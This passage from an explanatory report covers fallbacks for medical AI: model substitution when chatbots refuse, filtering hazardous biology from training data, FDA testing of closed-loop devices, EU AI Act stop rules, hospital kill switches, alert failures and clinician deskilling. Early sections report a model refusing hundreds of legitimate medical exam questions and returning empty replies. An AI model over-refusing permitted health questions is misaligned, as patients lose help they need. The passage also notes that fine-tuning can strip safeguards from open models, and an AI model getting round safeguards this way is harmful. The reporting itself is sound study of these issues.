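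On the licensing exam, Fable 5 answered 1,015 of 1,273 questions correctly, refused 222 and got 36 wrong. All three other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Even if those 215 included all 36 that Fable 5 got wrong, Opus 4.8 answered at least 179 of the refused questions correctly. Passing every refused question to Opus 4.8 would have raised the score from 79.7% to at least 93.8%.

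The loss is larger on difficult questions. On the specialist text exams, Fable 5 was right on 66.1% of the questions it answered, while Opus 4.8 scored 52.7% on the full set. The comparison is rough because the two scores cover different sets of questions. Anthropic also now uses the newer Opus 5 as its substitute for biology questions.

The gap in accuracy between a model and its substitute can be wider in some languages than in others. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the five proprietary models in *HealMed* each averaged between 79% and 84% on questions with fixed answers, while none of the other nine averaged above 60%. One of those nine, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged about 47% in these three languages, compared with about 74% in the six languages with more training text, including English. A developer who considered it as a substitute but tested it only in English would miss the danger to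 a patient writing in Zulu.

A substitute also has to be switched on. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that its own apps switch models by default and label the answer with the model's name. Companies that build products on its programming interface must set up the switch themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops without an answer from another model. That probably explains why Okonkwo and colleagues saw refusals and no substitute answers. Of the 305 refusals on the specialist text exams, 266 contained no text. If a health app without this setting blocked the 2 a.m. message, the sender might see an empty reply.

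The message itself is unlikely to trigger the current biology classifier. But the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a virology article the sender uploaded earlier might trigger a switch to the weaker model. That model would probably still recognize a possible heart attack, at least in English.

Replacing the model entirely with fixed rules is riskier. A rule that matches "chest pain" would miss this message, because the sender wrote "tight", and a rule for "heartburn" might return advice on indigestion. Rules work better as an addition to the model. Bayizere's program has a layer of rules that can raise a patient's urgency but never lower it, although its list of terms is empty because no clinician has validated one. A similar rule for chatbots could put the emergency instruction above the model's answer whenever the sender mentions the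 chest along with tightness, pressure or pain. If the rule missed an unusual phrase, the sender would still get the model's answer.

Such a message helps only if it reaches the people who need it. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health's suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than in cases where users described how they planned to harm themselves.

### Removing knowledge from the model

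The other restrictions leave the model's knowledge intact, so a clever prompt may still extract it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning hazardous biology. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered text. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. A weaker version used a classifier in the last stage of training to restore documents that seemed harmless.

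The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with questions on harmless subjects related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test that did not show them the answer choices together. They scored about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

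The case for removing dangerous knowledge is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot recall the copies, and a few hundred steps of further training can undo many other safeguards. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on hazardous biology text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a competing safeguard. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could likewise remove a safeguard by accident. Removing the knowledge might also help patients, since a model that lacks the dangerous details has less need for a broad classifier that also blocks ordinary health questions.

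The effect on medical answers is harder to judge from these experiments. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models kept harmless biology with high-school and college questions from MMLU, a standard exam collection. They left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlap with the hazardous material, but a loss of medical knowledge seems most likely there. Clinical subjects remained in a general average over 53 topics. If the topics counted equally, a ten-point drop in four of them would lower that average by less than one point. The models were also small, weren't trained as chatbots and answered exam-style questions, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they would advise patients.

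A filtered model would probably handle the 2 a.m. message normally, since warnings about heart attacks have little to do with biological weapons. If the sender adds that they have just recovered from a viral infection, an inflamed heart muscle becomes a more likely cause, and a model with less virology might explain it poorly or not mention it. The right advice would still be to call for help. The missing knowledge could matter more to a doctor asking about an unusual infection, and the doctor might not notice the gap, because a model that lacks a fact may guess instead of refusing to answer, as a restricted model would. Removing medical knowledge more broadly, to stop a chatbot from giving advice at all, could leave it unable to recognize the emergency.

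Removing knowledge from a model is also hard to reverse. A developer can adjust a classifier in weeks, as Anthropic did, but restoring the knowledge requires more training. Supplying the missing material with the question could partly solve this, since the filtered models performed well when researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. For open models this is a weakness, because a search tool could supply hazardous material too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company controlling access to its model could give only trusted users access to databases of the sensitive material. A hospital's infectious-disease team could then consult the missing virology, provided the company had verified the team beforehand.

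## Testing the fallback and satisfying regulators

Testing the fallback of a device that treats patients is harder than testing a restricted chatbot, which a developer can do by sending it messages. Testers have to cause a fault, observe how treatment changes over the following minutes, and find out whether a person can take over. The 2023 FDA guidance on closed-loop devices covers most of this work, although its recommendations are in separate sections on design, testing, training and labeling.

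### A test sequence for closed-loop devices

The recommendations make six steps, listed in the order a test team would need them. The table applies them to the norepinephrine system described at the start and lists relevant clauses from the 2020 edition of IEC 60601-1-10, which the FDA recommends that manufacturers follow.

| Step | Test on the norepinephrine system | IEC 60601-1-10 clauses |
|---|---|---|
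| 1. Describe every fallback mode | List what starts each mode, what the pump then does and what the anesthesiologist should do | 5.1, instructions for use; 8.2.2.3, fallback mode |
| 2. Inject faults | Disconnect the pressure signal, block the pump, cut the link between laptop and pump | 8.2.3.2, disturbance analysis |
| 3. Verify the transition | Confirm that the infusion rate does not jump or drop when control changes | 8.2.2.6, system responses |
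| 4. Time the users | Measure how long anesthesiologists take to notice the change and set a suitable rate | 6.1, usability; 6.2, alarm systems |
| 5. Try manual treatment | Confirm that the anesthesiologist can change the rate at once in every fallback mode | 8.2.2.3, fallback mode |
| 6. Check the log | Confirm that the device recorded the fault, the switch and every later action | 6.3, variable logging |

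The first step can expose gaps before testing begins. If nobody knows what the pump does when the monitor and the laptop fail together, the device's fallback for that case was never designed.

Testers can inject most faults without a patient. In an entirely virtual test, a computer simulates the patient, sensor, controller and pump. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real pump delivers fluid into measuring equipment. A computer calculates how a patient's blood pressure would respond, and a signal generator sends the corresponding signal to the real monitor.

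Virtual tests can cover far more cases than tests on real hardware. The FDA recommends considering interactions between faults as well as single faults. If a team identifies ten faults, they form 45 pairs, which makes 55 conditions to test. Trying each condition on 20 simulated patients at five points in an operation takes 5,500 runs. At an hour each on real hardware, that would be 229 days of continuous testing. The team could instead do all the runs virtually and repeat the worst few dozen on the hardware, which may reveal problems that the simulation omits, such as a pump that is slow to restart.

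Both kinds of test depend on the simulated patient. The FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate a controller on a patient model other than the one used to design it, and to check that model against independent data. Otherwise the designers' mistakes carry over into the test. If they assumed that pressure never falls faster than 2 mmHg a minute, the simulated pressure won't fall faster either, and every switch to the fallback will appear to come in time.

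The fifth step reflects the FDA's advice that a fallback mode should not impede a user who needs to take over. A pump could fail this step by requiring a code that the night staff don't have, or by rejecting a manual rate above the automatic system's limit. The pacemakers' Safety Mode would presumably fail too, because it disables the magnet response that clinicians use to force steady pacing.

The FDA suggests logging mode changes, clinicians' interventions, control inputs and anything else investigators would need to find the cause of a failure. The log would also show how often the fallback starts when nothing is wrong, which hospitals need to know to set a sensible switching threshold.

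Manufacturers should repeat the sequence when the device changes, as the two faults in Boston Scientific's first pacemaker update illustrate. A supplier may change a component, so the FDA recommends having a process to detect such changes.

### What to tell the user when a sensor disconnects

When a drug-delivery device loses its sensor and continues at a preset level, as in the example given earlier, the FDA recommends that it tell the user:

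- which mode it is now in;
- why it changed mode;
- how much drug it delivered in automatic mode;
- how the patient's vital signs have changed over time;
- how to resolve the problem.

If the user later resumes automatic control, the device should prompt them to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, so that it can apply its safety limits correctly.

The drug history is especially important when the controller has been working well. Suppose a patient starts to bleed internally, and over an hour the controller raises the norepinephrine rate fivefold to keep the pressure steady. No alarm sounds, because the pressure never falls. The FDA warns that closed-loop devices can hide a patient's deterioration in this way. If the sensor then disconnects, a message that gave only the last pressure would suggest that the patient was stable. Including the fivefold increase in the message would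 prompt the anesthesiologist to look for bleeding.

Testers should examine the preset level too, since a return to the usual starting rate would cut this patient's drug by 80%.

An earlier warning would also help, because the anesthesiologist would already be at the bedside if automatic control failed. The FDA recommends alerting users when a device is approaching its limits, for example when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

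### Whether users can respond in time

When a fallback relies on a person, the FDA recommends verifying that users can carry out the expected tasks. Test participants should receive the same training as real users. Testers should compare each response time with the time available, because an average can hide slow responses. If a fixed norepinephrine rate is safe for ten minutes and a new rate takes up to five minutes to work, any response that takes more than five minutes is a failure, even if the average is two minutes.

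A nurse who comes to a laboratory to test an alarm already expects it to sound. The FDA therefore recommends scenarios that can reveal complacency and automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without checking it. A more demanding simulation might take place months after training and have the nurse look after three patients for two hours before one device fails.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt, and the number of handovers determines how much. If the true failure rate is p and the handovers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n handovers is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

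(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 60 handovers produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. If users failed one time in 20, a test of 60 handovers would still have a 4.6% chance of showing no failures. When there are no failures in n handovers, the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Handovers | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 13.9% |
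| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the device falls back. If it falls back in one operation in 1,000, that rate means one failed handover in 20,000 operations. The 780G insulin pump exits automatic mode about 1.2 times a week, so the same rate would mean about three failures per user per year if every exit needed a prompt response.

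The calculation also assumes that the handovers are independent. If 12 nurses perform five each, one who misunderstands the display may fail all five. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 12 independent handovers, and the bound is 22%. The nurses also know what to expect after the first alarm. Sixty nurses performing one handover each would provide better evidence but cost more to recruit.

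Repeating a test can be even less informative for software, which may respond to the same fault in the same way every time. Testers therefore need to vary the timing, the fault and the simulated patient.

### Fault injection in an artificial pancreas

*Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) presents a virtual test system for automated insulin delivery. The system pairs one patient simulator with OpenAPS, a controller that people with diabetes run on their own equipment, and another with a simpler rule for basal and bolus insulin. This method is still useful for testing fallbacks.

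To choose realistic faults, the researchers searched FDA records from 2012 to 2021 and found 48 recalls of glucose monitors and 44 of insulin pumps. They modeled the problems as three kinds of software fault.

| Fault | What the test system does | A recall it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Replaces a value with zero | A glucose meter shut off at extremely high readings instead of displaying them as such |
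| Hold | Keeps using an old value | A receiver could get stuck on its start-up screen, leaving the patient without readings or alerts |
| Add or subtract | Shifts a value up or down | A cancer drug, hydroxyurea, could make sensor readings falsely high |

The researchers combined 14 fault scenarios with nine combinations of start time and duration and seven starting glucose levels, which gave 882 simulations. Each covered 12.5 hours after a meal. Adverse events followed in 33.9% of cases with the OpenAPS pairing and 39.3% with the other pairing. These figures do not show which controller is safer, because the simulated patients also differed.

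In one run, a false sensor reading began after 400 minutes. The controller sharply increased insulin although the patient's glucose was not high, and glucose fell below 2.8 mmol/L, a severe low. But about two-thirds of the runs had no adverse event, so a fallback that started at every fault would often interrupt safe treatment.

Zhou and colleagues did not test a fallback mode. A manufacturer could add one and repeat their runs with the same faults. Comparing the adverse events in the two sets of runs would show which ones the fallback prevents and which new ones it causes. Testers could easily miss the new ones if they compare only the totals.

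When the researchers gave a simulated patient the insulin doses recorded for a real trial participant, the simulated glucose matched the real values well for six hours and then diverged. They attribute the divergence to activity and food that the simulation could not predict. A similar simulation would therefore be better evidence for a two-hour fallback than for one that lasts all night.

Without injected faults, the OpenAPS pairing kept glucose in range 93.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% in the real trial. The researchers attribute the difference to the controller, but simulated patients may also be easier to treat than real ones.

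### Machine learning and other gaps in the guidance

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The FDA lists the document as final, but some of the law behind it has changed. In a note at the front, the agency now tells manufacturers to check the current quality-management rule, which took effect on February 2, 2026. It refers them to its online database for the current editions of IEC 60601-1-10 and other standards.

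The guidance leaves a larger gap for learned controllers. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training, and to explain how the patients in the data represent those who will use the device. But it gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

Tests that only disconnect or break parts would miss cases where a learned controller misjudges a patient even though every part is working. Testers could also alter the controller's output, for example by doubling every insulin dose while keeping each one below the fixed cap. The fallback passes if it starts before glucose becomes dangerous. Zhou and colleagues built a test system that can already change dose commands this way.

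*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents a structured safety argument for an insulin controller that predicts glucose with a neural network. One requirement is for the controller to interrupt safely when trustworthy control is not guaranteed. The researchers examined the prediction model in detail but did not develop the argument that it works safely inside the complete device. That argument would include the checks during use that are needed to trigger a fallback.

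Another requirement on their list is that the controller give additional insulin while glucose is below target. This is presumably a mistake, since more insulin would lower glucose further. But a test team that took the list literally would pass a dangerous controller, so clinicians should review the requirements before testing begins.

### The EU AI Act

European law will make some of these safeguards compulsory. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to intervene or to use a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Article 15 requires such systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, but the article does not prescribe a particular fallback.

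For the norepinephrine system, a stop button that ended only the automatic adjustment would therefore fit Article 14 better than one that cut off the drug, provided someone was there to take over.

Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that medical devices that use AI fall under both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will now apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act will apply from December 2, 2027.

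Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, a system that follows the relevant harmonized standards is presumed to comply with the law. Only one of the standards for high-risk AI had been published by then, and it concerns quality management, so manufacturers still have no harmonized standard for demonstrating a safe stop.

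The AI Act may also end up adding less to device law than its text suggests. A new paragraph, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on specific requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 15, where product law protects people at least as well. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes how legislators went further for machinery, moving it to a part of the Act that relies on the sector's own law.

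The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A norepinephrine controller would probably still count, whatever its manufacturer called it. But a manufacturer with a very good fallback might argue that a failure of the AI would endanger nobody. The fallback tests could then affect whether the high-risk rules apply. This argument would not work for a program that is itself the medical device, because the Act classifies those programs separately.

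The rules could change again before 2028. Law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's public health committee has since kept most of the wider proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. A manufacturer designing a device today therefore cannot be sure which law will govern its stop button in 2028.

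## Turning off hospital software and returning work to clinicians

Many hospital programs only give advice, so when a hospital turns one off, the work goes back to nurses and doctors rather than to a simpler controller. The hospital has to notice the fault, decide who may act and how much to turn off, start the substitute work, tell the staff, and decide when to restart the program.

### Planning the shutdown before launch

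*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that leaders at Parkview Health and elsewhere design an AI tool's off switch before launch. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the hospital system UCHealth can shut off its administrative AI agents immediately, logs all their activity and gives them no access to ordering. Stopping such an agent is relatively safe because it cannot order drugs or tests.

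*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that a hospital decide four things before launching a tool: which measurements would show that the tool has become unsafe, who makes the final safety decisions, how to pause or disable the tool, and what workflow replaces it. The advice is based on discussions with hospitals, developers and regulators, not on a comparison of hospitals with and without such plans.

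Hospitals seem to check AI tools less after launch than before it. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that, at a July meeting of about 50 health-system executives, faculty and sponsors, hospitals could describe their pre-launch checks in detail but said little about who checks a tool 18 months later. An off switch is of little use if nobody is checking whether the tool should be turned off.

### Noticing the fault

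Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston lost part of an alert for more than three years without noticing, as Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) describe in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. The alert was a conventional rule, not machine learning. It suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. Amiodarone is a heart-rhythm drug that commonly disturbs the thyroid gland.

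In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still checked for 40. Alerts continued for existing patients, whose records kept the old code, but not for new patients. Because the alert applied only after a year of treatment, the fault had no visible effect until then. Alerts then declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, Wright was demonstrating the software when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the rule the next day.

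The researchers estimated the loss by fitting a trend line to the alert's normal activity. The line predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but the system produced only 23,519, a shortfall of 29%. One patient can trigger many alerts, so the 9,774 missing alerts involved fewer patients, and the figures do not show how many missed a thyroid test. Nobody started a substitute because the alert had not been disabled deliberately.

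The team then plotted the activity of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days. Someone had apparently accidentally added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule. Faults that produced too many alerts were much easier to notice. After a software upgrade, the system sent about 1.24 million reminders instead of the expected 381,000, including a suggestion that a two-month-old boy have a mammogram. Users complained immediately, and staff fixed the fault within days.

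Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing performance reports. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but a hospital that relies on user complaints will probably miss an alert that stops firing.

Counting alerts would help if the hospital compared the count with a long-term forecast. The amiodarone alert fired about 20 times a day on average during the fault instead of 28, but the count fell so gradually that a comparison with the previous month might not have revealed the drop. Staff could check the alert more directly with a test patient whose record should always trigger it. They would have to prescribe the drug afresh for each test, because an old test record would have kept code 40 and still triggered the alert during the fault.

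### When the patients change

Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed that alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model had become too frequent. This AI system estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis within six hours on a scale from 0 to 100, and the hospital's alert threshold was 6. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

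*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured how the alerts had changed at Michigan and three other health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week relative to first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
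| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the daily total stayed between 863 and 983. A warning set just above that range would have gone off two weeks after the first case. The share of patients with an alert left its earlier range a week before the total did. This would have shown only that the mix of patients was changing, but that is a good reason to recheck a model.

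*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the Michigan alerts spurious and attributes them to dataset shift, in this case a change in the patients. A fever was a better sign of bacterial sepsis before the pandemic than on a ward full of COVID-19 patients.

The alert counts cannot confirm this, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. If only patients who never triggered alerts had left, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9% to about 14% (953 of 6,634). The further rise to 21% required additional alerts, some of which may have been correct. The pause could therefore have removed false alarms, useful warnings or both.

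### Who may turn it off

At Michigan, nurses reported the problem and a committee on clinical AI made the decision. This process can work for an alert that staff can ignore in the meantime, but if the committee meets only once a month, it is too slow for a tool that starts giving dangerous advice. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) recommends an oversight group with real authority that meets often enough to keep up with the technology.

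Duke Health assigns each AI tool a clinical owner and a model owner. Flagging an incident as AI-related in its reporting system brings in a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team. Joyce and colleagues also recommend that, where possible, different people deploy and oversee a tool, since someone who championed it may be slow to stop it.

A workable rule could match authority to the number of patients affected. A doctor could disregard the tool for one patient, an on-call owner could pause it across the hospital for a day, and the committee would have to approve anything longer. Letting any employee stop the tool for everyone is sensible only if a few hours without it do little harm. That was plausible for sepsis alerts in 2020. Wong and colleagues noted in 2021 that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes. A program that adjusts drug doses would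 need a stricter rule, because patients may depend on the next adjustment.

### How much to turn off

Full shutdown is often unnecessary. The hospital could return to an earlier version or disable the tool for only some patients or tasks, depending on the cause of the fault.

| Fault | Would an earlier version help? | A narrower response |
|---|---|---|
| An upgrade sends reminders for the wrong patients (Brigham) | Yes, because the upgrade introduced the fault | Restore the earlier version |
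| A drug's code changes in another system (Brigham) | No, because the earlier rule looks for the same old code | Keep the alert on, list the patients it misses and correct the rule |
| An outside drug-classification service fails (Brigham) | No, if it relies on the same service | Turn off the affected alert until the service works |
| The mix of patients changes (Michigan) | Probably not, if its developers also used data from before the pandemic | Raise the alert threshold or pause alerts on affected wards |

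The classification failure made an alert recommend aspirin or a similar drug for patients already taking one. The alert fired 94,343 times in 19 days, when 24,751 were expected. Users reported the problem almost at once, but the teams took weeks to find and fix the cause. Turning off that one alert would have stopped the bad advice without affecting the other 200. Doctors would then have had to identify the patients who needed the drug without the alert's help.

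Disabling a tool for some patients works only if staff can identify those patients. Michigan could have turned off sepsis alerts for people with COVID-19, but this would have required prompt test results and removed the warning for COVID-19 patients who developed bacterial sepsis. A higher alert threshold would have kept warnings for patients with the highest scores, although those scores might have been wrong too.

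### Starting the substitute and telling staff

In their published accounts of the Michigan pause, Wong and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues do not describe what replaced the alerts or how patients fared. An obvious candidate was an older type of warning based on simple rules about temperature, pulse, breathing and white blood cells. But COVID-19 can cause fever and rapid breathing, so those rules could have produced many of the same false alarms. A nurse or doctor examining the patient could use more information, including whether another illness explained the fever.

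Suppose a hospital has 400 patients, and nurses must check each one for sepsis every eight-hour shift. If a check takes three minutes, the checks take 20 hours per shift, which would occupy two and a half nurses full time. If ward nurses with five patients each do the checks instead, each spends 15 minutes per shift. This is manageable on an ordinary day, but in a surge a nurse might have ten patients and not have the 30 minutes needed to check them.

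Staff also have to know that the tool is off, or they may be reassured when no alert appears. A useful message for the ward screens might read: "Sepsis alerts are OFF on all adult wards. A patient without an alert may still have sepsis. Check every patient once per shift." The message should also give a contact and the time of the next update, and it should reach temporary staff and the next shift.

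After a silent failure, the hospital also has to find the patients the software missed. At the Brigham, the corrected rule did much of this automatically, because it applied to every patient taking amiodarone who was overdue for a test. It would not have found people who had already stopped taking the drug.

### Whether clinicians can still do the work

A substitute workflow assumes that clinicians can do the task without the software. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues tested this assumption at four centers in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen.

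The centers introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the system. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations by 19 endoscopists, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

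| Examinations without AI | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |
| Average adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Average advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ examinations, the usual formula is

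(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here the part after the ± sign is about 4.5 percentage points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But it is wide, ranging from 16 to 105 fewer patients per 1,000 with a detected adenoma. The formula does not account for anything else that changed between the two periods.

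The patient mix and the workload both changed. The share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection, while the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. After adjustment for sex, age and the reason for referral, the odds of detection were still lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do much of the looking.

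Much of the fall in the detection rate came from a few doctors. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's result is compatible with no change. An unusually good three months followed by an ordinary three could produce this pattern, and Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centers with the highest initial rates.

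Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, above the later rate without AI but below the rate before AI was introduced. The doctors' skill may have declined, with AI only partly making up for it. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or hastier examinations, which would lower the rates both with and without AI. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI during the same months could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study had none.

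Published criticism makes some of the same points. Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, argues in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that differences between the patients probably remained after adjustment. Zhou also notes that the initial detection rate was below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply in the US. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the study's title, suggest that doctors may be redirecting their attention to other parts of the task. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong.

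In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues were more cautious in their reply to the letters, saying that the work generated a hypothesis but did not prove it.

A 2026 trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after AI use, across 5,013 colonoscopies. The seven inexperienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of patients before AI use, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after its removal. The odds of detection after removal, adjusted for differences between patients and examinations, were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

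These doctors apparently neither lost skill nor gained much lasting skill. However, the interval is still consistent with a fall from 31.9% to about 27%, and the study did not directly test the Polish finding, which concerned very experienced doctors. Loss of skill in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but unproven. A hospital should measure how well its doctors work without AI before relying on them as the fallback.

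### A written plan without staff

A fallback plan does not control a risk if nobody is available to carry it out. Assigning manual checks to an unfilled nursing post, for example, leaves the probability of harm unchanged. If manual checks would prevent 80% of the harm but staff can reach only a quarter of the patients in time, the fallback prevents 20% of it.

WellSpan Health's AI assistant handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, according to the American Hospital Association. If each call took a person five minutes, replacing the assistant would require about 11,700 hours of work a month, or roughly 75 full-time employees. A plan for staff to take over the calls would be unrealistic at any hospital without those employees.

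The plan can still help if it ranks the work by urgency. WellSpan's assistant makes calls to arrange overdue care and to monitor safety. Suppose 5% of the calls are safety checks that cannot wait. Making those 7,000 calls would take about four full-time employees, and the people who already review the assistant's interactions might be able to help. The hospital would have to record the postponed calls as residual risk and decide how long that risk is acceptable.

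Breast-screening clinics, which would need about 80% more readings without the AI, could have the same difficulty.

### Practice, reserve staff and drills

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals have begun to adopt safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgment. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling practice with AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without AI.

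Clinicians who practice on patients without AI may find fewer adenomas, because AI often improves detection. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration found higher detection with AI at every skill level, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't.

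If doctors turn AI off for one examination in ten to stay in practice, 100 of every 1,000 patients lose its help, and on the pooled figures about eight fewer have an adenoma found. If the AI is unavailable for another 20 patients, and practice fully prevents the six-point drop in detection that the Polish study reported, only about one more patient has an adenoma found. On this measure, the gain would offset the loss only if failures affected about 133 patients in every 1,000. The loss would be smaller at hospitals where AI adds little. Zhou's own unit saw no significant benefit in a three-month trial and did not keep the system.

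Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve doctors' skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, far more than most hospitals would schedule, yet their skill may have declined. Feedback might matter more than the amount of practice. Doctors could search recorded colonoscopies for growths and then see what they missed, which would take time but wouldn't lower detection for any patient.

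Audits cost little, but they are slow to detect a decline in one doctor's performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 each per period, so a hospital would have to pool results across doctors and might not be able to tell which doctors need help.

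Reserve staff deal with a shortage of people more directly, but idle reserves are expensive. If a tool is off for five days a year, a hospital that keeps a dedicated replacement team available every day pays for 73 days of staffing for each day it uses. Hospitals could instead train people whose ordinary work can wait, such as staff who do audits or teaching, and reassign them when the tool fails. This is much cheaper, but it won't work if the emergency that disables the tool also takes those people away. During the first wave of COVID-19, for example, a hospital would have struggled to find anyone with time to spare.

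Drills can show whether the plan works. They might reveal that the paper forms are out of date or that night staff cannot find the off switch. A two-hour drill for 30 nurses, held twice a year, takes 120 hours of staff time annually. The case for drills rests mostly on reasoning and on experience in other fields, such as aviation. The crew of Air France Flight 447, for example, had not practiced the failure they faced. A hospital could start with the tools whose loss would do the most harm within an hour.

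### When someone outside removes the tool

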